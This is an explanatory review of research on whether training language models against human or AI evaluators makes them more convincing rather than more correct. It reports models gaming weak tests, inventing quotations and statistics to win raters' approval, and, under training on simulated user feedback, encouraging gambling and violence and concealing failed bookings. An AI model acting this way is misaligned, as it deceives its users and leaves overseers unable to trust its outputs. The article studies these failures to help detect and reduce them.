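# Does optimizing AI against evaluators make it more persuasive than correct?

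## How approval can rise without correctness

A language model first learns to produce text by predicting a very large body of existing text. Developers then usually train it further on ratings of its own answers, given by a person or another model. This training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The approach is attractive because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, but a judge can rate a wrong answer highly, and the training then rewards that answer. Such training might make a model right more often or better at looking right, and researchers have run experiments since about 2022 to find out which.

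The *policy* is the model being trained or selected. The *evaluator*, or judge, is the person or model that scores the policy's outputs. The *approval rate* is the share of all outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct or good. *Accuracy* is the share of all outputs that are correct according to a check the evaluator does not control, such as an answer key or hidden software tests.

### Optimizing against an evaluator

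Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of optimizing AI against evaluators. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people would choose. The model being trained, called the *policy*, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce more high-scoring answers. Most of the optimization therefore relies on the reward model's imitation of human judgments, with little direct input from people.

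In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the ratings. It may compare pairs of answers, as the human raters did, or accept or reject one answer at a time. In some versions, the same model both writes and judges the answers.

Best-of-N involves no training. A developer samples N answers from the policy, has the evaluator score them, and keeps the top one. The method can only pick from what the policy already produces, but with a large N, the chosen answers can look quite unlike the policy's typical output. If the evaluator consistently misses some kinds of flaws, it will tend to pick answers that have them.

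All of these raise the score. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises because the policy exploits the evaluator's errors, not because it does the task better.

### The arithmetic of approval

Two rates describe how an evaluator behaves on a given set of outputs. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so

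approval = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right, both before and after training. Training raises the share of correct answers that evaluators approve from 80% to 85%, and the share of wrong answers they approve from 40% to 65%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers accepted | 400 | 425 |
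| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 325 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 67% | 57% |

The approval rate rises by 15 points, although the policy is no better at the task. Wrong answers account for 12.5 of those points, and an accepted answer is now less likely to be correct, which the approval rate alone does not show.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call the identity the classical misclassification relationship. They trace the usual correction to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Solving the identity for accuracy gives (approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate). The correction can be large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*,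 illustrate it with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would approve 30% of the answers from a model that is always wrong and 90% of the answers from a model that is always right.

The correction works only if the two rates still hold for the outputs being evaluated, and optimization tends to change them. Suppose somebody measured the evaluator in the table before training and reused those rates afterwards. At 75% approval, the formula would give an estimated accuracy of (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or 87.5%, for a policy that is right half the time.

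A judge's true and false positive rates can differ between models even when nobody has trained a model against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate by the answer key, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The gap between the judge's true and false positive rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A false positive rate therefore depends on both the evaluator and the policy, and an experimenter has to measure it again whenever the policy changes.

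Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, rearranges the identity to show that approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. The gap can be at most 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but up to 80 for one that is right 20% of the time. Large gaps should therefore appear on tasks that are hard for the policy, and an experiment on easy questions may find only a small gap even if the evaluator is easy to fool.

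### Three claims of different strength

The claim that training made a model persuasive but not correct can mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that approval rises more than accuracy. If the evaluator approves fixed shares of correct and wrong answers, approval rises by only part of any gain in accuracy. For example, if it approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises approval by four points. So when approval rises more than accuracy, at least one of those rates must have changed. The change could be harmless. A policy that learns to explain its correct answers more clearly might raise the approval rate for correct answers from 80% to 95%. With accuracy constant at 50%, overall approval would then rise from 60% to 67.5%, and the evaluator would approve no more wrong answers than before.

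A stronger claim is that wrong answers become harder to catch, so the evaluator's false positive rate rises. This matters to anyone who uses the evaluator as a filter, because a larger share of wrong answers gets through.

The strongest claim is that accuracy falls because the evaluator's preferences pull the policy away from right answers it used to give. In the table above, the first two claims hold but this one doesn't, since the policy became harder to supervise without losing accuracy.

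The order reflects seriousness, not logic. The false positive rate can rise even when approval rises *less* than accuracy, and this case is the main trap in interpreting these experiments.

### When only the subtle errors are left

Suppose again that a policy gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong. The evaluator accepts 20% of the 300 obvious errors and 70% of the 200 subtle ones. It therefore accepts 200 of the 500 wrong answers (60 obvious and 140 subtle), a false positive rate of 40%. If training then fixes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the false positive rate rises to 70%.

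The policy in this example has not learned to mislead. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, and the evaluator now accepts 140 wrong answers instead of 200. If the evaluator still accepts 80% of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 67% to 82%. The policy improved on every measure a user would care about. The share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts went up because the mix of errors changed, which is called the *composition effect*.

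A simple control is to compare the same questions before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) counts false positives only on questions that the model gets wrong both times. In the example above, this leaves the 200 subtle errors. Their acceptance rate is 70% both before and after training, so the apparent effect disappears.

Another control is to check that the number of wrong answers has hardly changed. If training removes only 10 of 500 errors, and the evaluator had been rejecting all ten, the false positive rate rises only from 40% to 40.8%. Zhou uses this check on a policy trained against its own verdicts. The judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% while the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the removal of easy errors cannot explain the increase. A stable total can still hide some turnover, with subtler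 errors on other questions replacing old ones, but the same-questions control accounts for this.

Neither control, however, rules out that a policy may keep failing a question but fail it more plausibly, simply because it has become a better writer or reasoner. There is good evidence that general ability has this effect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Nobody had trained any of the solvers against these judges. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. The comparison covers only problems on which every solver produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's errors were not confined to a harder set of questions. Weaker solvers made more surface mistakes, such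 as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to go wrong early and then reason consistently from the mistake.

To test whether reward hacking or training in general made wrong answers more convincing, an experimenter can train the same policy with the same algorithm and data, but reward agreement with the answer key. If wrong answers become equally convincing, the cause is training in general rather than the evaluator's errors. In Zhou's version of this comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's approval by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. Training on the answer key raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between approval and accuracy by less than one point. The flat accuracy in the first case is also some evidence against a general effect of training, since a policy that had become more competent overall should have answered more questions correctly.

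### Early work on reward models and raters

Two papers had described most of this concern before anyone measured false positive rates in this way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how performance on the real objective changes as a policy is optimized further against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the *gold* reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a policy against the proxies.

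The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Two short formulas fitted the curves. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, a standard measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved. Then

- for best-of-N, gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*);
- for reinforcement learning, gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d*).

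The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on factors such as the proxy's size. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and further selection lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data gave better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues separate two causes of the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward. The first is noise. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half is luck. The proxy then overstates the progress, but noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is that the policy starts producing outputs unlike those the proxy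 was trained on. For instance, a proxy may have learned from its examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves the answer.

The pattern has held up. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and found that more preference data helps against overoptimization, but slowly. The best achievable gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, multiplies that square root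 by only 1.4.

The gap discussed so far is between a reward model and the raters it imitates. Raters' judgments can also differ from the truth, but Gao and colleagues could not detect this because their design treats the gold model as right by definition. They say the main limitation of their work is that labellers may choose an option that only appears to be what they want.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied that second gap in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They use *sycophancy* to mean that a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had already compared, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the raters preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive features.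 But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then wrote up 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed the misconception with replies that corrected it. To produce the endorsements, they prompted a model to agree convincingly with the user and used best-of-N sampling to keep the reply that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096, so these wrong answers were already optimized for approval. The reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, but that figure overstates the problem because it compares a full, well-written reply with a terse one. When the correction also explained the mistake, the endorsement usually scored lower, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher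 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model made a policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it. In another test, the researchers instructed a policy to be sycophantic and kept the best of 4,096 replies on the hardest misconceptions. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model reduced endorsements only modestly, to about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

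Later work has narrowed the finding about raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of agreement often came where agreement was appropriate. This evidence suggests that human ratings reward unwarranted agreement only in some cases, depending on the subject, how open the user seems to correction, and the instructions to the raters.

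## Human raters after RLHF: the 2024 study and its re-analysis

Raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. In 2024, Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of paid human evaluation to test whether training on such preferences (RLHF) also makes errors harder for people to catch. They reported that RLHF left accuracy almost unchanged, while people accepted many more wrong outputs. Other researchers later inspected the code and found that, in the reading task, the model had usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

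Wen and colleagues use the term *U-Sophistry*, with U for "unintended", for cases where a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers without its developers intending it. The term implies nothing about the model's own aims. They contrast it with *I-Sophistry*, which researchers produce on purpose by telling a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on bad behaviour or giving it a reward with a deliberate loophole. Most earlier experiments on misleading models studied I-Sophistry, so a sceptic could reply that the behaviour would not appear in ordinary training. The study's main novelty was therefore its claim to have used a standard pipeline with ordinary rewards, which the re-analysis disputes.

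### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* is what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer. The *human reward* is one person's verdict, given under a time limit. The *training reward* is what training optimizes, an automatic stand-in for that verdict such as a reward model's score.

The 2024 researchers expected the reward model to inherit people's weaknesses, since developers build it from people's judgments. If raters fall for rhetoric, a reward model that imitates them will probably reward rhetoric, and a policy that learns to exploit the reward model may then mislead raters too. But exploiting the reward model doesn't always mislead people. In many known cases of reward hacking, the policy finds outputs that score well but that any reader would reject at once, such as a barely readable summary that does well on a word-overlap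 metric. U-Sophistry occurs only if the habits the policy learned from the reward model also work on people.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers reduced the four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

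Both policies had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For reading, the researchers took the base version of Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 problems with reference solutions. These fine-tuned models are the "before" in every comparison. To get the "after", they applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, with one of three training rewards:

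- **Task-specific reward for reading.** A reward model learned to imitate human verdicts on answers and their arguments, using 8,525 examples from an earlier study of debate between AI models.
- **General reward for reading.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer.
- **Simple tests for programming.** A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that most of the initial model's programs passed.

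No human feedback entered the programming training run directly, because Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. They instead built a rule to imitate how raters had checked programs in a pilot study, which was mostly by writing a few easy tests, 2.4 on average, without large numbers or long strings. The rule's results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between the full set of tests and the raters. The rule therefore imitated these raters fairly well, but it was an extremely weak check, because a policy could satisfy it completely while failing nearly all the other tests.

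### The raters

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. After a practice round they dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly any who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, and kept 10. Any bias from this screening should make the raters harder to fool than an unscreened group.

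Raters on the reading task had three minutes to look at the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. The passages were far longer than most people can read in that time. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could write and run tests. Raters did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

Raters gave their confidence that each output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the output. Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Raters on the programming task earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence. The payments rewarded correct verdicts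 but also discouraged raters from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities.

### What changed after training

Accuracy barely moved in any of the three setups, while approval and the raters' mistakes both went up.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming, simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
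| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. People became 50% to 60% more likely to accept a wrong output. These rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the composition effect cannot explain the rise.

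The other two rows suggest that almost all the added approval went to wrong outputs. Mistaken verdicts are either approvals of wrong outputs or rejections of correct ones, so if accuracy stays fixed, the change in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the change in approval and the change in mistaken verdicts. On that assumption, approved wrong outputs rose by about 11 points as a share of all outputs for the task-specific reward, 8 for the general reward and 14 for programming. Approved correct outputs changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points, so with the task-specific reward people accepted fewer correct answers than before. A policy that had only learned to write more clearly should have gained approval for its correct answers too.

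Wen and colleagues drew a modest sample of 250 questions per comparison. On 200 of these, the policy was either right both before and after RLHF or wrong both times. They split these 200 evenly between right and wrong, which leaves about 100 wrong answers for measuring the false positive rate, and reweighted the data to estimate the overall figures. With one verdict per output, the difference between two rates measured on 100 outputs each has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The reported increases are about 2.7 to 3.5 times that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, though their exact sizes are uncertain.

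The researchers also compared each rater's mistakes on the two models, to check whether a few gullible raters had produced the averages. Error rates went up for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is not surprising with ten raters.

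The raters also did not seem to try less hard on the trained model's outputs. Programming raters spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Time spent is weaker evidence for the reading task, because raters used the full three minutes in both conditions, so their times could hardly have differed.

### Training on the true reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the training reward with the oracle reward, which rewarded the reading policy only for choosing the correct option and the programming policy only for passing all the tests. They then collected human verdicts on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

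Training on the oracle reward controls for the general effects of training better in programming than in reading. In programming, the program is the whole output, and raters became more confident and better calibrated when the policy had trained on the full tests. In reading, the oracle reward did not depend on the argument, so the policy was not trained to write persuasively. Its arguments were weak, and many raters chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The low false positive rate could therefore reflect poor writing as much as an absence of exploitation. A fairer control would have rewarded both correct answers and good arguments for them.

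### How the trained models persuaded people

The raters also explained their verdicts, and Wen and colleagues used these comments to work out what had changed. On the reading task, both the initial and the trained model invented evidence, but the initial model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's was convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with fabricated quotations that put the economic benefits in billions of dollars. A rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". In other cases, the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

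The trained model also argued more consistently, sticking to one side of a question. The initial model sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which raters noticed at once. When the trained model's reasoning failed, it tended to fail at a single step in an otherwise orderly argument. On a question about how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from fully open ones, a rater found its logic reasonable even though one of its causal steps was a fallacy.

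The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. This happened even when the trained model's program passed fewer of the official tests (in one example, 26.8% against 58.3%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that handle simple inputs, and people test with simple inputs.

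The wrong programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and higher *cyclomatic complexity*, a count of the independent paths through a program. Raters who could not follow the logic relied more on their tests, which the programs passed. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This removed the clues that had led raters to other faults.

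Finally, Wen and colleagues tried to detect the incorrect programs with a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had built one for "sleeper agents", models that an overlapping team had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% at separating good from bad behaviour, where guessing would score 50%. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and searched over its settings. They conclude that a detector for intended deception may not work on the unintended kind. We would also expect the probe to fail if the model had no internal representation of its programs as wrong. A sleeper agent has learned two distinct behaviours that a probe can tell apart, whereas a model that has learned only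 to satisfy easy tests may process its correct and incorrect programs in much the same way.

### What the re-analysis found in the code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to extend the study's experiment to AI feedback, using its public code. The findings first appeared in a LessWrong post in December 2025, and ICLR accepted a version for its 2026 blog-post track. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong that incentive is under standard RLHF.

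When the re-analysts ran the reading task with the general reward model and the original settings, the reward model's score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But they noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They had not known that the fine-tuned model Wen and colleagues had released as their starting point already answered B 88.5% of the time.

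A policy that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time on any two-option test. In effect, the policy in the original study argued for whichever option was in the position it usually picked, so we can learn little from its flat accuracy about whether it favored being persuasive over being right.

Chandna and colleagues traced the likely cause to the length of the prompts. The code cut each passage off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some shortening was necessary because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the answer. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the response was no. GPT-4o picked the correct option from the full passage more than 90% of the time, so its estimate is useful.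 However, the prompt required the passage to support an unambiguous answer, and a reader could sometimes have made a good guess from less.

A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would have scored about 57%, so almost all the available reward had to come from making the arguments more persuasive. A policy that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong cannot limit that persuasiveness to the correct ones.

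The reward models made the problem worse because they received no passage, only the question, the options and the policy's answer with its argument. They couldn't check quotations, so the policy wasn't penalized for inventing them. The raters in the earlier debate study hadn't read the whole passage either, but they had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the text.

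Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the original paper does not mention these choices anywhere. An appendix table in the paper by Wen and colleagues lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive the beginning of it. Readers therefore could not have learned from the table what either model received, and nothing in the paper shows how severely the code shortened the passages.

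The programming runs had a milder version of the problem. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which truncated roughly 30 to 35% of them, and capped the programs at the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest the cap may have rewarded dense code, which would help explain why the programs became less readable. They did not test this, and in their forum post they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the programming result.

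### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required a longer context, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can process 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered, whereas the original policy had to answer first and then justify its answer. They asked the reward model whether the policy was correct, and a tag on each quotation showed whether its exact words appeared in the passage.

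As the reward model's score increased, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The answers also became fairly well balanced between A and B. The training curves in the appendix start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%. The starting figure is worse than guessing, probably because unfinished responses were counted as wrong. Early in training, the policy often ran out of space before it reached an answer.

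Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they ran an *ablation*, repeating the experiment with one component removed. They kept the new model and prompts, but again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference between a policy that learns to answer correctly and one that does not.

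The missing text does not account for everything. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in accuracy. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the ablation, where the passages were still missing. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which says the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have played some part, but the team lacked the computing budget to find out which, since a single run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They argue that the original result looks fragile in either case, because a different 8-billion-parameter model or a modest change of prompt was enough to remove it.

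Their definition of reward hacking is also too narrow to settle the question about persuasion. If a policy's accuracy stayed at 50% while its wrong answers became more convincing, this test would find no reward hacking. But the policy would still show the effect that Wen and colleagues measured in people, which did not depend on a fall in accuracy. Ruling out that effect in the ablation would require measuring how often an evaluator accepts wrong answers before and after training.

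The fully repaired run has the same gap. It reached 72% accuracy, but nobody has tested whether people find its wrong answers, the remaining 28%, harder to catch than the initial model's errors on the same questions, so its false positive rate is unknown. The run is still good evidence that this kind of training can make a policy more accurate when the policy has the text and the reward model can check it.

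### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The two groups discussed the findings before publication but did not agree. The forum post includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, while the ICLR version only summarizes their position. In the reply, they describe the study as a *model organism*, a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They write that the design included flawed reward models but not the deception of people. They say they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argue that if every hackable reward counted as an intention to produce misbehaviour, ordinary human preference models would count too.

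They also defend the setup as realistic. People with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer, and a reward model without the passage simulates that limit. Truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and while the leading laboratories may afford training on long texts, many other companies cannot. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

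The point about intention is fair, because nobody has shown that Wen and colleagues rewarded deception as such, and rewarding plausible arguments is not the same as instructing a model to lie. But presenting the result as a model organism is a weaker claim than the paper originally made. It described misleading behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and readers could reasonably take the result as a sample of what ordinary RLHF does.

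The setup is easier to defend as realistic for the reward model than for the policy. Evaluators often know less than the system they evaluate, and an experiment on flawed supervision has to include some such handicap. But the policy's lack of the passage has nothing to do with the evaluator's limits. A developer who noticed that a model could not answer seven out of eight training questions would fix the data before training. Even the reward model's handicap was larger than the one it was supposed to imitate, since the study's raters had the passage in front of them for three minutes.

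### What still stands

The human measurements still stand after the re-analysis, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study or object to how the raters worked. In all three setups, raters with a financial incentive to be right accepted many more wrong outputs after RLHF. In the reading task, the policy learned persuasive habits from a reward model that could not check anything, and those habits also worked on people who could look at the passage. However, the raters were weak judges even before RLHF, when they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. Neither research team tested people with more time or expertise.

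The claim about standard RLHF is now much weaker, at least for reading. Neither the policy nor the reward model had the passage in either reading setup, and when Chandna and colleagues fixed this in one setup, they got the opposite result for accuracy. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, which seems likely because it was also trained without the passage, but they did not test this.

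In the original paper, training on the oracle reward raised accuracy in the reading task, which counts against the strongest version of the criticism. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy had at least some room to become more accurate, and training on the flawed reward didn't produce that improvement. There may not have been much room, though, because a policy that guesses whenever the text is missing can reach only about 57% accuracy.

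The programming result is better supported. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, so the policy could often have found a correct solution. The control run with the full tests raised accuracy and had much less effect on the false positive rate. If that run had the same token limits, the limits alone cannot explain why people accepted more wrong programs. The main weakness is that the reward used only two easy tests, a much cruder check than most developers would knowingly use for training, although it imitates how students judged programs in ten minutes. The result applies most directly to training against a small, predictable set of checks.

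Other experiments give some support to the general concern, though they don't measure the same thing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF and counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds became much more common when the model acted as a shopping assistant. On political questions the increases were smaller, ranging from about 4% for paltering and unverified claims to about 10% for weasel words. The comparison covers only the language of the responses, so it cannot show whether people believed more false statements.

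Fabricated evidence, the most striking tactic in the reading task, is also hard to trace to the reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study with an analysis plan registered in advance, compares models at different stages of training. Invented citations became more common at some stages and less common at others. Prompting models to cite sources increased invented citations far more after post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, than in base models. The researchers had predicted that reward hacking would produce a targeted increase, but they found a broad one. They suggest a simpler explanation, which is that post-training teaches models to comply with requests, so models asked for sources they can't look up will invent some. To distinguish this from reward hacking, they say, researchers would have to change the reward itself and compare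 the resulting models.

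## Training on the reactions of users and audiences

The raters in the 2024 study earned more when their verdicts were right. Most people who react to a chatbot have no such incentive and aren't trying to check whether its output is correct. They tap a thumbs-up because a reply pleased them, or they leave a conversation with a changed opinion, and a developer can turn either reaction into a training reward.

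Experiments with such rewards measure outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much a policy agrees with its users, how far it shifts people's attitudes, and how many false claims it makes. Agreeing more with users isn't an error when they are right, and people can change their minds for good reasons. False claims count against accuracy, but an increase in them doesn't show that anyone believed them.

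### User feedback and annotator feedback

RLHF usually relies on annotators, whom a developer pays to rate outputs by written guidelines. Feedback from users is free and plentiful. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators' priorities often differ from those of the people who use a model. User feedback may therefore also be closer to what the developer wants to know.

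The main extra risk is that the policy can get information about who is judging it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that in ordinary RLHF the policy has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can therefore exploit only the errors that annotators tend to share. A chatbot often has a good deal of information about its user, from the current conversation or stored memory of earlier ones, so it can learn to exploit one kind of user and behave well with the rest. Annotators who chat with the model before rating it reveal some of the same information.

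From this, Williams and colleagues infer that the 2024 results with paid raters probably understate the effect of training on user feedback. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by training one policy on both kinds of feedback. Users also have an advantage over annotators because they live with the results. For example, a user whose flight was never booked will find out when they try to travel, but a thumbs-up given during the chat comes too early to reflect that.

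### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on feedback from users it can exploit. Language models played all the users, and no real person rated anything. The experiment covered four settings:

- In *booking-assistance*, the user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The policy calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see.
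- In *therapy-talk*, the user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants encouragement to carry on.
- In *action-advice*, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation, which can raise their later ratings.
- In *political-questions*, the user's question gives away a political opinion, and agreement earns a better rating.

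In each round of training, the policy talked to a fresh sample of users, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Real users mostly give just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, if they give any feedback, so the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the policy with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely, without needing two replies to the same prompt. They repeated these rounds until ratings stopped rising.

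The starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well except in some action-advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In therapy-talk, the policy encouraged gambling, theft and violence. In action-advice, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, and users made that choice much more often. In political-questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views. The same training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

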